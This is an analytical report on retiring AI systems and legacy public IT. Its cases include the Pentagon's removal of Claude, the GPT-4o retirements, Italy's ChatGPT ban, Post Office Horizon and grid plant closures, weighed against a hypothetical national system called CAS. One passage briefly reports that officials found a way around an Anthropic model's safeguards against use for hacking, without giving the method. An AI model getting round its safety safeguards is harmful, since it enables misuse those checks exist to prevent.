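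Palantir, a defence technology company, had also built Claude into its Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use Maven to search satellite images, drone footage and other material. Claude and other models helped them identify possible targets, and officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days.

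Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude had no connection to weapons and worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software. If it stopped working, analysts could still read the reports themselves, but far more slowly.

### Users who did not want to switch

Three weeks after the order, Reuters reported in an article carried by Military Times that staff and contractors were delaying compliance. One contractor said that the Pentagon's career technology staff hated the decision because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. The contractor called Claude the best model available and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some searches of large datasets were being done in Microsoft Excel again. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to sift data, and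 some delayed because they were still using Claude to build new workflows.

Others delayed because they didn't believe the deadline would hold. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle within the six months. Contractors were asking whether to dismantle their Anthropic tools in a way that would let them be restored quickly. Users in the earlier model behaved the same way when they expected an extension.

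But these users had more to fear from missing the date. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". The president and the defense secretary had set the kind of immediate penalty for delay that the deferral model requires.

Many of the people Reuters quoted were anonymous, and some had built the systems they now had to take apart, so they may have exaggerated the trouble. Their complaints still show that the resistance came from people like them. Claude did nothing to prevent its removal, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the change if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

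### The move to other models

Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. After a backlash, OpenAI added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted, according to Scientific American, so changing suppliers did not fully resolve the original dispute. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with several of Anthropic's rivals, DW reported.

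Putting those models into use took much longer. A source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another was simple. But Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

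| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Hegseth allows six months |
| 19 March | 20 | Reuters reports a forecast of 12 to 18 months for recertification |
| 8 June | 101 | Tests of rival models continue |
| 27 August | 181 | Hegseth's six months end |
| 2 September | 187 | The 180 days in Davies's memo end |
| 10 September | 195 | A senior official says about 90% of the work has moved |
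| 5 October | 220 | The Pentagon says it no longer uses Anthropic's products |

The forecast of 12 to 18 months came from Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor called RunSafe Security, who had helped the military adopt chatbots. The whole move took a little over seven months. Saunders was describing the certification of a new system to replace an old one, but much of the Pentagon's move consisted of putting new models into a platform it already had, which may need less approval. The Pentagon could also have saved some of the time by doing less thorough security reviews. Contractors also usually have little reason to promise that a job will be quick.

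Kahn drew the opposite lesson from the missed deadline, telling the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play" once they are integrated. She is right that removing Claude took time, but seven months was fast by the standard she gave in March, when she said that installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, gave the 90% figure at a conference on 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

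The BBC's report, available on MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, includes the Pentagon's statement of 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence gathering, analysis and operations against Iran. Multiple sources also said Claude was embedded in Maven.

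Use in late September fits Michael's own figures, which left about 10% of the work to move. The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, whose knowledge may have been out of date, and its report doesn't give the exact date when Claude last ran in Maven. Maven also sends data to several models, so Palantir could have moved the main workflows while some users kept access to Claude. Michael, for his part, wanted the removal to look quick and painless. If the June tests involved Maven, they left little time for its move to be months old by early September. It is likely that most of Maven had moved by early September and that some use of Claude, perhaps inside Maven, continued until the end of the month.

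Since October the ban seems to have held, at least for military operations. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael said Anthropic's return was not up for discussion. When a CNBC interviewer asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is narrower than the statement of 5 October and does not rule out other uses.

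Anthropic's newer models also made it harder for the Pentagon to stop using the company's products entirely. In May Michael described Mythos, a model particularly good at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, as a separate national security matter for the whole government. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute. But DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, lost access to Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic was also subject to a separate export-control order that month. A government that has removed a supplier's old model may still want its next one, and each new release gives officials another reason to ask for an exception.

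### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the designation while the case there continued. The judges did not want to manage how the military obtained vital AI during a war.

On 27 August, the day Hegseth's six months ran out, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and that the designation under one of the two laws was unlawful. Part of her evidence was that the Pentagon had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a risk, and had kept negotiating a contract afterwards. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

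The rulings conflict on whether the Pentagon had good grounds to call Anthropic a security risk, but both allow it to drop Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and MeriTalk explains that the appeals ruling lets it keep excluding Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work. Most of the work had probably moved off Claude before either court gave a final ruling.

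On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed similar decisions that favoured the executive three times since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would remove the label, but the Pentagon would not have to take Claude back.

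In April the judges deferred to the government, which helped the removal because the government wanted Claude gone. The same deference could keep an incumbent system in place. If the ministry wanted to keep CAS past 31 December and told a court that people would freeze without it, judges who are reluctant to second-guess the military about AI would probably be as reluctant to second-guess a ministry about electricity.

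### What the military lost

Michael said in September that the move had "been great". He told reporters that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He was defending his own policy, but he may well be right about the models. AI improves so quickly that a ChatGPT released in the summer could easily be better than the Claude the military was using in the winter. In that case, the improvement would come from half a year of progress, and switching to a newer Claude might have achieved it too.

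A user's complaint in the same article by Vincent is also weaker evidence than it looks. An official who pays for Claude at home said that 20 minutes with it could replace four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday unclassified work, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their inbox. The removal did not cause this problem, because Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating over putting Claude on that platform when they fell out.

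The clearest losses are those Reuters described in March, when people did by hand what Claude had done for them and developers faced rebuilding their agents. It is unknown how long these losses lasted. Kahn also worried about mistakes, because she expected users who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong to keep checking for its errors while the new model made different ones. Such errors may never come to light in intelligence work, so the lack of reported disasters is only mildly reassuring.

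Despite these losses, the Pentagon benefited by ending its dependence on a single model. Michael said that dependence was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals and left troops with worse tools. He now wants to use several models at once, partly because the leading model changes almost every month. The Pentagon had used Claude on classified networks for more than a year before it corrected this mistake, and it did so only after a quarrel with the supplier.

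### How far the case resembles CAS

During a war, the Pentagon removed the only model on its classified networks, with six months' notice and no successor installed. This is good evidence that a government can replace an AI system it depends on if its leaders insist, but much weaker evidence that they would insist on a routine end date. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic in public, so backing down would have embarrassed them. The minister responsible for CAS has no dispute with its maker and would probably find an extension less embarrassing than a blackout.

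The Pentagon could also choose among several strong competitors, which other customers had kept in business. Judge Gregory Katsas remarked at a hearing in May that AI would be "totally different" in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). With progress that fast, a rival that is slightly worse when the order comes may be better by the deadline. But CAS's rival has had no customers for software that runs a country's benefits and power stations, so it would have to prove itself on work it has never done.

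Claude's role was also much smaller. It advised analysts, who could fall back on Excel and their own reading while engineers connected its replacement, so a slow week only delayed their work. CAS makes the decisions itself, and the grid could not run for a week without them. The Pentagon's experience would be more comparable to replacing a system that only drafted benefit decisions for officials to check.

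Finally, the military had used Claude on classified networks for only about 15 months when the order came, and most of its analysts had learned their jobs without it. At Lockheed's rate of forgetting, someone who stopped doing a task by hand in late 2024 would have kept about 54% of the skill by February 2026, compared with about 2% after eight years of CAS.

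## Retirements and sudden withdrawals of public AI models

Members of the public have also lost AI models they used every day, sometimes overnight. The models' makers or a government withdrew them, and most later came back.

| Model and date | Who decided | Notice to users | What people could use instead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 1 April 2023 | Italian regulator | A day or less | Coding assistants, or ChatGPT through a disguised connection | Back after four weeks |
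| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | None | GPT-5 | Back within days for paying users |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks | GPT-5.2 | Still retired |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | US government | None | Older Claude models, rivals' models | Back after 19 days |

### GPT-4o's two retirements

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, the longest run since the original model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and made GPT-5 the default. Some users complained that this had broken their way of working, and others that they had lost a friend. By 10 August, chief executive Sam Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended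 on for work. The model returned only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder notes in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and the protesters were probably a small fraction of them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts, from only 381 accounts, that used the campaign's hashtag that week. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a shared protest, but the evidence for this is only that complaints about choice and demands for rights tended to appear together.

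A small group could win an extension because OpenAI still had the model and only had to offer it again. Officials could restart a stored copy of CAS in much the same way.

Six months later, OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It had since used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies were. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

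Users disputed what that figure meant. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* reports one complaint that usage had fallen only because GPT-5.2 was the default and GPT-4o was behind a paywall. The objection is fair, since people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o, and it makes the figure a poor measure of how many people preferred the model. The figure is a better guide to how many would have to change their habits when it was withdrawn, and even 0.1% of 700 million would be 700,000 people.

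It is less clear that people liked the successor better. Altman conceded that GPT-5.2 wrote less well because OpenAI had concentrated on coding, reasoning and mathematics, according to ABP Live. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model. Many campaigners did not accept the newer models as an adequate replacement. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, rejects the common complaint that the newer ones had less empathy. GPT-5.2 probably satisfied most people, but not those who cared most.

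The order of events may have mattered more. In August, people lost the old model on the day they got the new one. Before the second attempt, ChatGPT used the successor for 190 days unless users paid for GPT-4o and selected it. Wu reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected.

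OpenAI sent nearly all new work to the successor during the extension, so dependence on GPT-4o shrank. In the earlier deferral model, dependence on CAS grows. An extension for CAS could avoid that growth if the successor took new benefit claims from the first day while CAS went on handling old ones. If CAS kept taking all the new claims, another six months would make it harder to remove.

OpenAI also had its own reason to finish retiring GPT-4o, because it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. Unlike the minister responsible for CAS, the company itself paid for any delay, since it had to keep the model running.

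### What businesses and developers kept

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from some services much later than from others. According to OpenAI's help pages, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it until 3 April 2026 in Custom GPTs, assistants they had configured for particular tasks. Developers could also still use GPT-4o through the API, the interface for building a model into other software. VentureBeat reported in November 2025 that developers would lose one chat version in mid-February, with about three months' notice, but would keep access to others.

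The GPT-4o that remained in the API differed somewhat from the one ChatGPT users had lost. OpenAI had kept changing GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and in February it withdrew the chat version in the API that followed those changes. Wu points out that the newest fixed version left in the API dated from November 2024. Someone who moved to the API to keep a familiar GPT-4o would have got an older one.

The remaining general versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, about 17 months after the first attempt to retire the model, according to OpenAI's list of API retirements. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice of this final date, compared with six months for GPT-5. On the same page, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline.

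The page also says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. A published end date may therefore bind only customers who cannot negotiate an exception. A government is the kind of customer that could negotiate one, so a term limit on CAS would have to forbid the ministry from buying an exception.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter had proposed that OpenAI release the weights, without the training data or methods, so that people could run the model themselves and OpenAI would not have to. If the weights of CAS were published, the state could keep a working archive without the maker's help, but any agency with enough hardware could also keep using CAS in secret after the maker cut off its service.

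### An order that took effect the same night

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within about seven hours. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone to comply, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality. By 12:25 a.m., Kahn (2026) had reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that they were off.

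Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards against using Fable 5 for hacking. It replied that the method was narrow and had found only minor, already known flaws that rival models could also find. Some observers saw the order as further punishment after the Pentagon dispute. Others suggested in Kahn's article that a company that calls its product dangerous should expect a government to believe it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

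The Commerce Department needed only one evening to remove Claude, compared with the Pentagon's seven months, because the department did not have to keep anyone's work going. It sent a letter to one American company, which complied, and customers had to handle the disruption themselves.

Most customers probably managed easily. The withdrawn models were only days old, so few organisations could have retrained staff or closed offices because of them. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available through the same accounts, so customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. Measuring how much people depended on Claude would require withdrawing all the Claude models, including those that businesses had used for years.

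The case is still a warning for any country whose incumbent system comes from abroad. If an American company made CAS, a similar order could end the system's work on a date that nobody in the country had chosen, with no successor ready. It might also remove the successor, if that were American too. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

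### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The effects of the Italian ban, though it happened earlier, have been better measured. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored it on 28 April after meeting the regulator's conditions (Fortune, 2023). Because the ban began suddenly and only in one country, economists could compare Italian programmers with those elsewhere.

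The best-known result on Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban, a 50% fall in output, comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). The paper used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to measure the chance that a programmer with a listed employer or other organisation would release a finished version of software on a given day. That chance, normally only about 2.4%, fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban, then returned to normal. The programmers' total activity did not change measurably. Google searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, jumped on the first working day, so many Italians were probably looking for a way around the ban.

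Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 programmers. They found no significant overall effect on output over the first four working days. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that took time to fix.

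In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 programmers for 16 weeks. Italian programmers' output was 6.4% lower during the ChatGPT ban and returned to normal afterwards. Output fell by 15.2% among the least experienced quarter. The researchers say this group had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, although the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

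The two later studies disagree about beginners, and the different lengths of time they cover can't fully explain why. Even in the first week alone, Bonabi and colleagues found a drop of about 8%, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found none. Bonabi and colleagues compared Italy with different countries, defined beginners more narrowly, and measured how much people produced, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky's main results measure only whether people produced anything that day. Programmers as a group seem to have lost little and recovered within weeks, but it is unclear whether beginners were better or worse off.

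Even a firm result would be of limited use now, because ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began and answered questions in a chat window. Programmers who hand whole tasks to AI agents would probably lose much more from a ban. People could also get around the ban, and GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding assistant, remained available throughout.

### Attachment, notice and substitutes

Users' emotional attachment to GPT-4o kept it in ChatGPT for six more months, but OpenAI still retired it in February. Longer notice might not have prevented the trouble this attachment caused. Anthropic gave two months' notice before it shut off its Claude 3 models in 2025, and about 200 people still attended a funeral for them in San Francisco, according to Platformer. Few people are likely to mourn an AI tax assessor, but if claimants dealt with CAS through a friendly assistant that remembered their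 circumstances, some might well object to losing it, and a minister would find their letters harder to ignore than a supplier's.

Notice matters more for people who have work to move to another model. After the August protests, Platformer argued that users should get at least several months' notice, except where a model risks catastrophic harm. The February retirement was not reversed despite only two weeks' formal notice, but most users had by then spent six months with the successors. Two weeks would have been far too short for a ministry that still ran everything on GPT-4o.

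In all of these cases, people had something else to use on the first day. The cases therefore don't show what happens when a model becomes unavailable and nothing can take over, as could happen on the grid.

Routine upgrades such as the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 are especially weak evidence about CAS, because customers stay with the same supplier and learn nothing about leaving it. OpenAI chose the date and the successor for that move, and its retirement list recommends only its own models as replacements.

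ChatGPT users could also switch individually. Someone who disliked GPT-5 could pay for the old model, try a rival or do the task without AI, and a bad answer mostly affected the person who had asked for it. A benefit claimant, however, can't choose which system decides the claim. If the successor to CAS wrongly stops a payment, the claimant needs an official who can explain the decision and a court that accepts the system's authority to make it, neither of which OpenAI had to arrange when it changed ChatGPT's default model.

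## Older public systems that outlived their planned retirement

No AI system has yet served a country for decades, but accounting software, tax databases and power stations have, and many are still running years after their planned retirement dates. Auditors, courts and journalists write far more about these systems than about those retired on time. These cases can therefore help explain how retirements get delayed, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

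### Post Office Horizon

British post offices use Horizon to record sales, handle banking and balance their accounts. Fujitsu runs it under a contract dating from July 1999. Faults in the software made it look as if money was missing from branches, and courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software*. By the end of September 2026, victims had received over £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

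In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained bugs that could have caused the shortfalls. Seven years later, branches still use it, mainly because more than 11,500 of them had nothing else to run on. The court also found the latest version far more reliable than the original, which made it easier to keep. Horizon did more harm than CAS would do by wrongly stopping thousands of payments, so such a failure might not be enough to make the government remove CAS.

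The Post Office first tried to leave Fujitsu in 2013, when it began moving to a group of suppliers that included IBM. It cancelled the project in 2015. Shaun Turner, a former Post Office executive, told the public inquiry he had heard of concerns about cost and timing. An anonymous source in Computer Weekly's *Post Office paid IBM millions when it ended proposed contract* said Fujitsu had reportedly lobbied the chief executive every week to drop the plan. Both accounts could be true, since a supplier that wants to stay will naturally stress the cost and risk of leaving.

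The contract was then due to end in March 2023. Instead, the Post Office kept extending it:

| Date of decision | New end date | Stated value | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | March 2024, with an option for another year | £42.5m | Too risky to change supplier before a new system was ready |
| April 2023 (data centres only) | March 2024 | £16.5m | A move to the cloud had failed |
| November 2024 | March 2026 | £63m | The in-house replacement was late |
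| November 2025 | March 2027 | £41m | The Post Office was still choosing a new supplier |

The failed attempt to move Horizon to the cloud is a warning about partial replacements. According to the Post Office's *Extension of Horizon Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services* (2023), the move ran into technical problems that the organisation could not afford to solve, so Horizon went back to Fujitsu's data centres.

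The in-house replacement, New Branch IT, did worse. Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued?* reported in 2024 that the project's budget had grown from £180 million to £1.1 billion and that it was up to five years behind. Government reviewers rated it "currently unachievable". Consultants from Public Digital found that the team was largely copying Horizon's functions into new software, had hardly consulted the people who run branches, and was building a till system from scratch for no clear reason. They also thought adding staff would not fix the project. The Post Office abandoned it in May 2025.

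By then Fujitsu had become reluctant to stay, and the Post Office was asking it for more time. Fujitsu's account manager, Walton, wrote *Email regarding POL's request to extend use of Horizon services* in reply to a formal request that the Post Office had sent in November 2023. Computer Weekly reported a year later that Fujitsu would continue only if it believed the Post Office had a workable plan to replace Horizon.

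The Post Office gave almost the same reasons for keeping Horizon in two 2025 notices, both titled *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*. In March, it described Horizon as five systems in one, written in outdated programming languages, and said it could not simply hand the system to another supplier. In November, it repeated this while explaining that it was choosing a supplier to take Horizon over. Accenture signed a contract to do so in 2026. Probably no new supplier could have taken over by March 2026, but only because the Post Office did not begin its search until the summer of 2025.

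The Post Office also argued in *IT services* (2021) that an extension would avoid two changes of supplier within two or three years. It now faces two transitions anyway, because Accenture will first run the old system and branches will later move to a new one.

Procurement rules did little to stop the extensions. The Post Office could extend the contract without competition partly because each increase was below half of the original price of £846.7 million. It counted the latest increase as 4.8%. But the contract's total value has reached £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original, though some of that growth may be inflation. The total has risen by £156.5 million since April 2023.

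Each extension also looked cheap compared with the replacement it postponed. The replacement contracts advertised in 2025 were worth £492 million including tax, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. That is about ten times the cost of another year with Fujitsu. The comparison is inexact because the contracts cover many years of service, but an official in the deferral model would make it.

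In late 2026 Horizon still has no firm end date. OneView Commerce will supply the new tills under a £141 million contract announced in August, after the Post Office delayed signing three times. The Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* describes the timetable as still in preparation. Fujitsu's contract runs to March 2027, and the Post Office has warned that it may need another six to twelve months. Its interim technology chief, Paul Anastassi, wants all of Horizon removed before 2030, according to Slashdot's *After 16 Years, 'Interim' CTO Finally Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon*. He counts more than 80 components, of which Fujitsu manages only half, so Horizon could easily outlast Fujitsu's contract.

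### Tax and police records

The Individual Master File, the US Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) main record of individual taxpayers' accounts, has been in use since the 1960s. In 2022 the IRS announced that it would finish replacing the file by 2030. A year later, *Information Technology*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called the completion date unknown. The IRS had suspended two projects essential to the replacement and moved their staff to work it considered more urgent. By then the IRS had been trying to replace the file for well over a decade.

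Horizon's contract expires, so the Post Office has to publish a reason for every extension. But the IRS owns its software, so the master file stays in use if nobody acts. Managers could keep it for another decade without ever deciding to, because each year they decided, probably quite reasonably, that the tax season mattered more than replacing it.

Lack of money can't be the whole explanation. In August 2022 Congress gave the IRS tens of billions of dollars, partly to modernise its computers. GAO's *Information Technology* (2024) found that the IRS had still not fully updated its plans to include the new funds. The agency spent $1.5 billion on modernisation in fiscal 2024 and then paused the work in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration*.

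Some projects have since resumed, but under different people. FedScoop's *IRS cuts leave filing season operations, modernization work 'in flux'* reports that the IRS dismantled the office that managed many of them, and GAO counted seven commissioners between January and August 2025. The agency also cut its IT staff by 42% in a year, according to FedScoop's *IRS inventories rose in 2026 following staff cuts, programming delay*. A replacement that takes ten years needs continued support through several changes of leadership, while the old system stays in use as long as it works. AI that rewrites old code could shorten the replacement, but a new commissioner could still cancel it.

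The cost of this delay is harder to state than Horizon's because the IRS pays no extension fee. The agency has to keep finding people who know an archaic programming language, and there are fewer of them each year. Accounting Today's *IRS dropped plans to modernize some of its outdated systems* reports that about a third of the agency's applications are considered outdated, with ages ranging from 25 to 64 years.

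Britain's Police National Computer, which officers use to check criminal records, shows that a working successor isn't enough to retire an old system either. It dates from 1974, and the government planned to replace it by 2020. The new service already answers queries about people, vehicles and property, but many police organisations and connected systems haven't moved to it yet, according to Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*. The government is therefore paying for both. It will switch off the old computer only after police forces confirm that they can manage without it, which it expects in late 2027 or early 2028. This safeguard is sensible, but it means the switch-off must wait for the slowest force. The current £9.5 million maintenance contract ends in March 2027, the month the main migration is due to start, so another extension seems likely.

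### TSB's move in April 2018

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, shows what can happen when managers keep to a date too firmly. It rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds, but its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a system of its own. TSB planned the move for November 2017, postponed it once, and carried it out over a weekend in April 2018.

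TSB's customer data arrived safely, but the new system failed as soon as people began using it. Customers could not log in, and some saw other people's accounts. TSB repaired the system while customers were using it, and service did not return to normal until December. The failure cost the bank £330 million that year, and about 80,000 customers left. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million. They later fined its former chief information officer.

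In a 2019 review commissioned by TSB, the law firm Slaughter and May criticised the board for accepting a new date about four months after the original one when some of the work was around seven months late. The bank had also tested the new system's performance under load in only one of its two data centres. It moved nearly all customers at once, so problems that moving a small group first might have revealed affected them all.

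Simply waiting longer might not have helped TSB, because the same tests might well have missed the same faults a year later. The delay was useful only if somebody worked out what work remained, set the date from that, and was willing to move it again if the tests went badly. The officials responsible for CAS would have a harder choice, because every postponement also makes the next end date less credible.

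### Power stations and the grid

Electricity grids have the nearest thing to a standing procedure for retiring something people depend on. When an owner wants to close a power station, someone else checks whether the grid can cope. The case of Brandon Shores, a coal plant near Baltimore, shows the steps:

1. **Notice.** In April 2023 its owner, Talen Energy, told the regional grid operator, PJM, that it would close the plant on 1 June 2025.
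2. **Reliability study.** PJM simulated the grid without the plant and found that power lines would overload and voltage could collapse across the area.
3. **Paid extension.** PJM cannot force an owner to keep a plant open, so it negotiates a payment. Federal regulators approved $145 million a year until the end of May 2029, which electricity customers pay.
4. **Construction.** PJM ordered new transmission lines and equipment, at a cost of about $800 million, so that power from elsewhere could replace the plant's output. It expected them around the end of 2028.
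5. **Closure.** Talen can shut the plant once the grid no longer needs it.

A plant kept open past its planned retirement can still close once its replacement is ready. NRG wanted to close the last coal unit at its Indian River plant in Delaware in 2022. The grid operator, PJM, found that it still needed the unit, and customers paid to keep it open, potentially until the end of 2026. The new transmission equipment that would replace the unit was ready early, so the unit closed in February 2025.

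Unlike Horizon's extensions, this one covers a specific gap. PJM, which doesn't own the plant, decides whether the grid needs it and names the power lines that will make it unnecessary once they are ready. The Post Office's extensions gave it time for whatever plan it had that year, and the plan changed from moving to the cloud, to building software in-house, to using outside suppliers.

The procedure is expensive, though. The extension has to last about as long as the substitute takes to build, minus the owner's notice period. For Brandon Shores, the substitute took about 5.7 years and the notice was about 2.2, which leaves three and a half years at $145 million a year, or roughly $500 million. Customers could have saved most of this if PJM had started on the lines earlier. PJM could not know when Talen would want to leave, but parliament has known the end date of CAS for eight years. Even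 if its successor took six years to prepare, CAS would need no extension had someone started the work in the second year.

### The emergency orders of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the US Department of Energy began using its emergency powers under the Federal Power Act to keep power plants from closing. Eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to keep running. A week later it did the same for two oil and gas units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania. Each order could last up to 90 days, but the department renewed them repeatedly, which kept the plants available into 2026.

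Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, had already bought a gas plant to replace much of the lost output, and the regional grid operator had approved the closure. Keeping the plant open had cost a net $80 million by the end of September 2025, according to the company. Regulators let it recover the money from customers across much of the Midwest.

The department argued that the Midwest might run short of power in extreme weather, and that demand was rising while dependable plants were closing. The body that sets reliability standards for North American grids had also rated the region at elevated risk that summer. But a region can need more power without needing one particular old plant. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the orders in court.

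In December 2025 the department extended the practice to plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado. One of them, Craig Unit 1 in Colorado, had broken down eleven days before the order and was still out of service. Its owners had planned to close it the day after the order, but instead had to prepare to repair it.

A 90-day emergency order is easier to repeat indefinitely than PJM's four-year extension of Brandon Shores, although it may sound more limited. The Brandon Shores extension comes with a construction project that will remove the need for it. An emergency order doesn't require anyone to build anything, so the case for renewing it is about as strong after 90 days as before. Like any extension that users come to expect, the order also gives owners less reason to prepare for the next closure.

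### A tax system that New Zealand replaced

New Zealand's tax department, Inland Revenue, replaced a system much like the Individual Master File. Its old software, called FIRST, dated from the early 1990s and handled most taxes as well as payments such as family tax credits. The department moved this work to a new system in stages:

| Date | Main work moved |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Goods and services tax |
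| April 2018 | Several smaller taxes |
| April 2019 | Income tax and family tax credits |
| April 2020 | Student loans and retirement savings |
| October 2021 | Child support |

Inland Revenue reported that it finished on time and within budget.

Inland Revenue bought a product that other tax authorities already used, whereas the Post Office tried to write its own. The government also simplified some tax rules, so the new software did not have to reproduce every quirk of the old. Most importantly, Inland Revenue started with one tax and applied what it learned from each move to the next. FIRST kept handling the rest, so the country depended on it less after every stage. TSB, by contrast, moved nearly all its customers at once, so any fault in the new system could affect them all at the same time.

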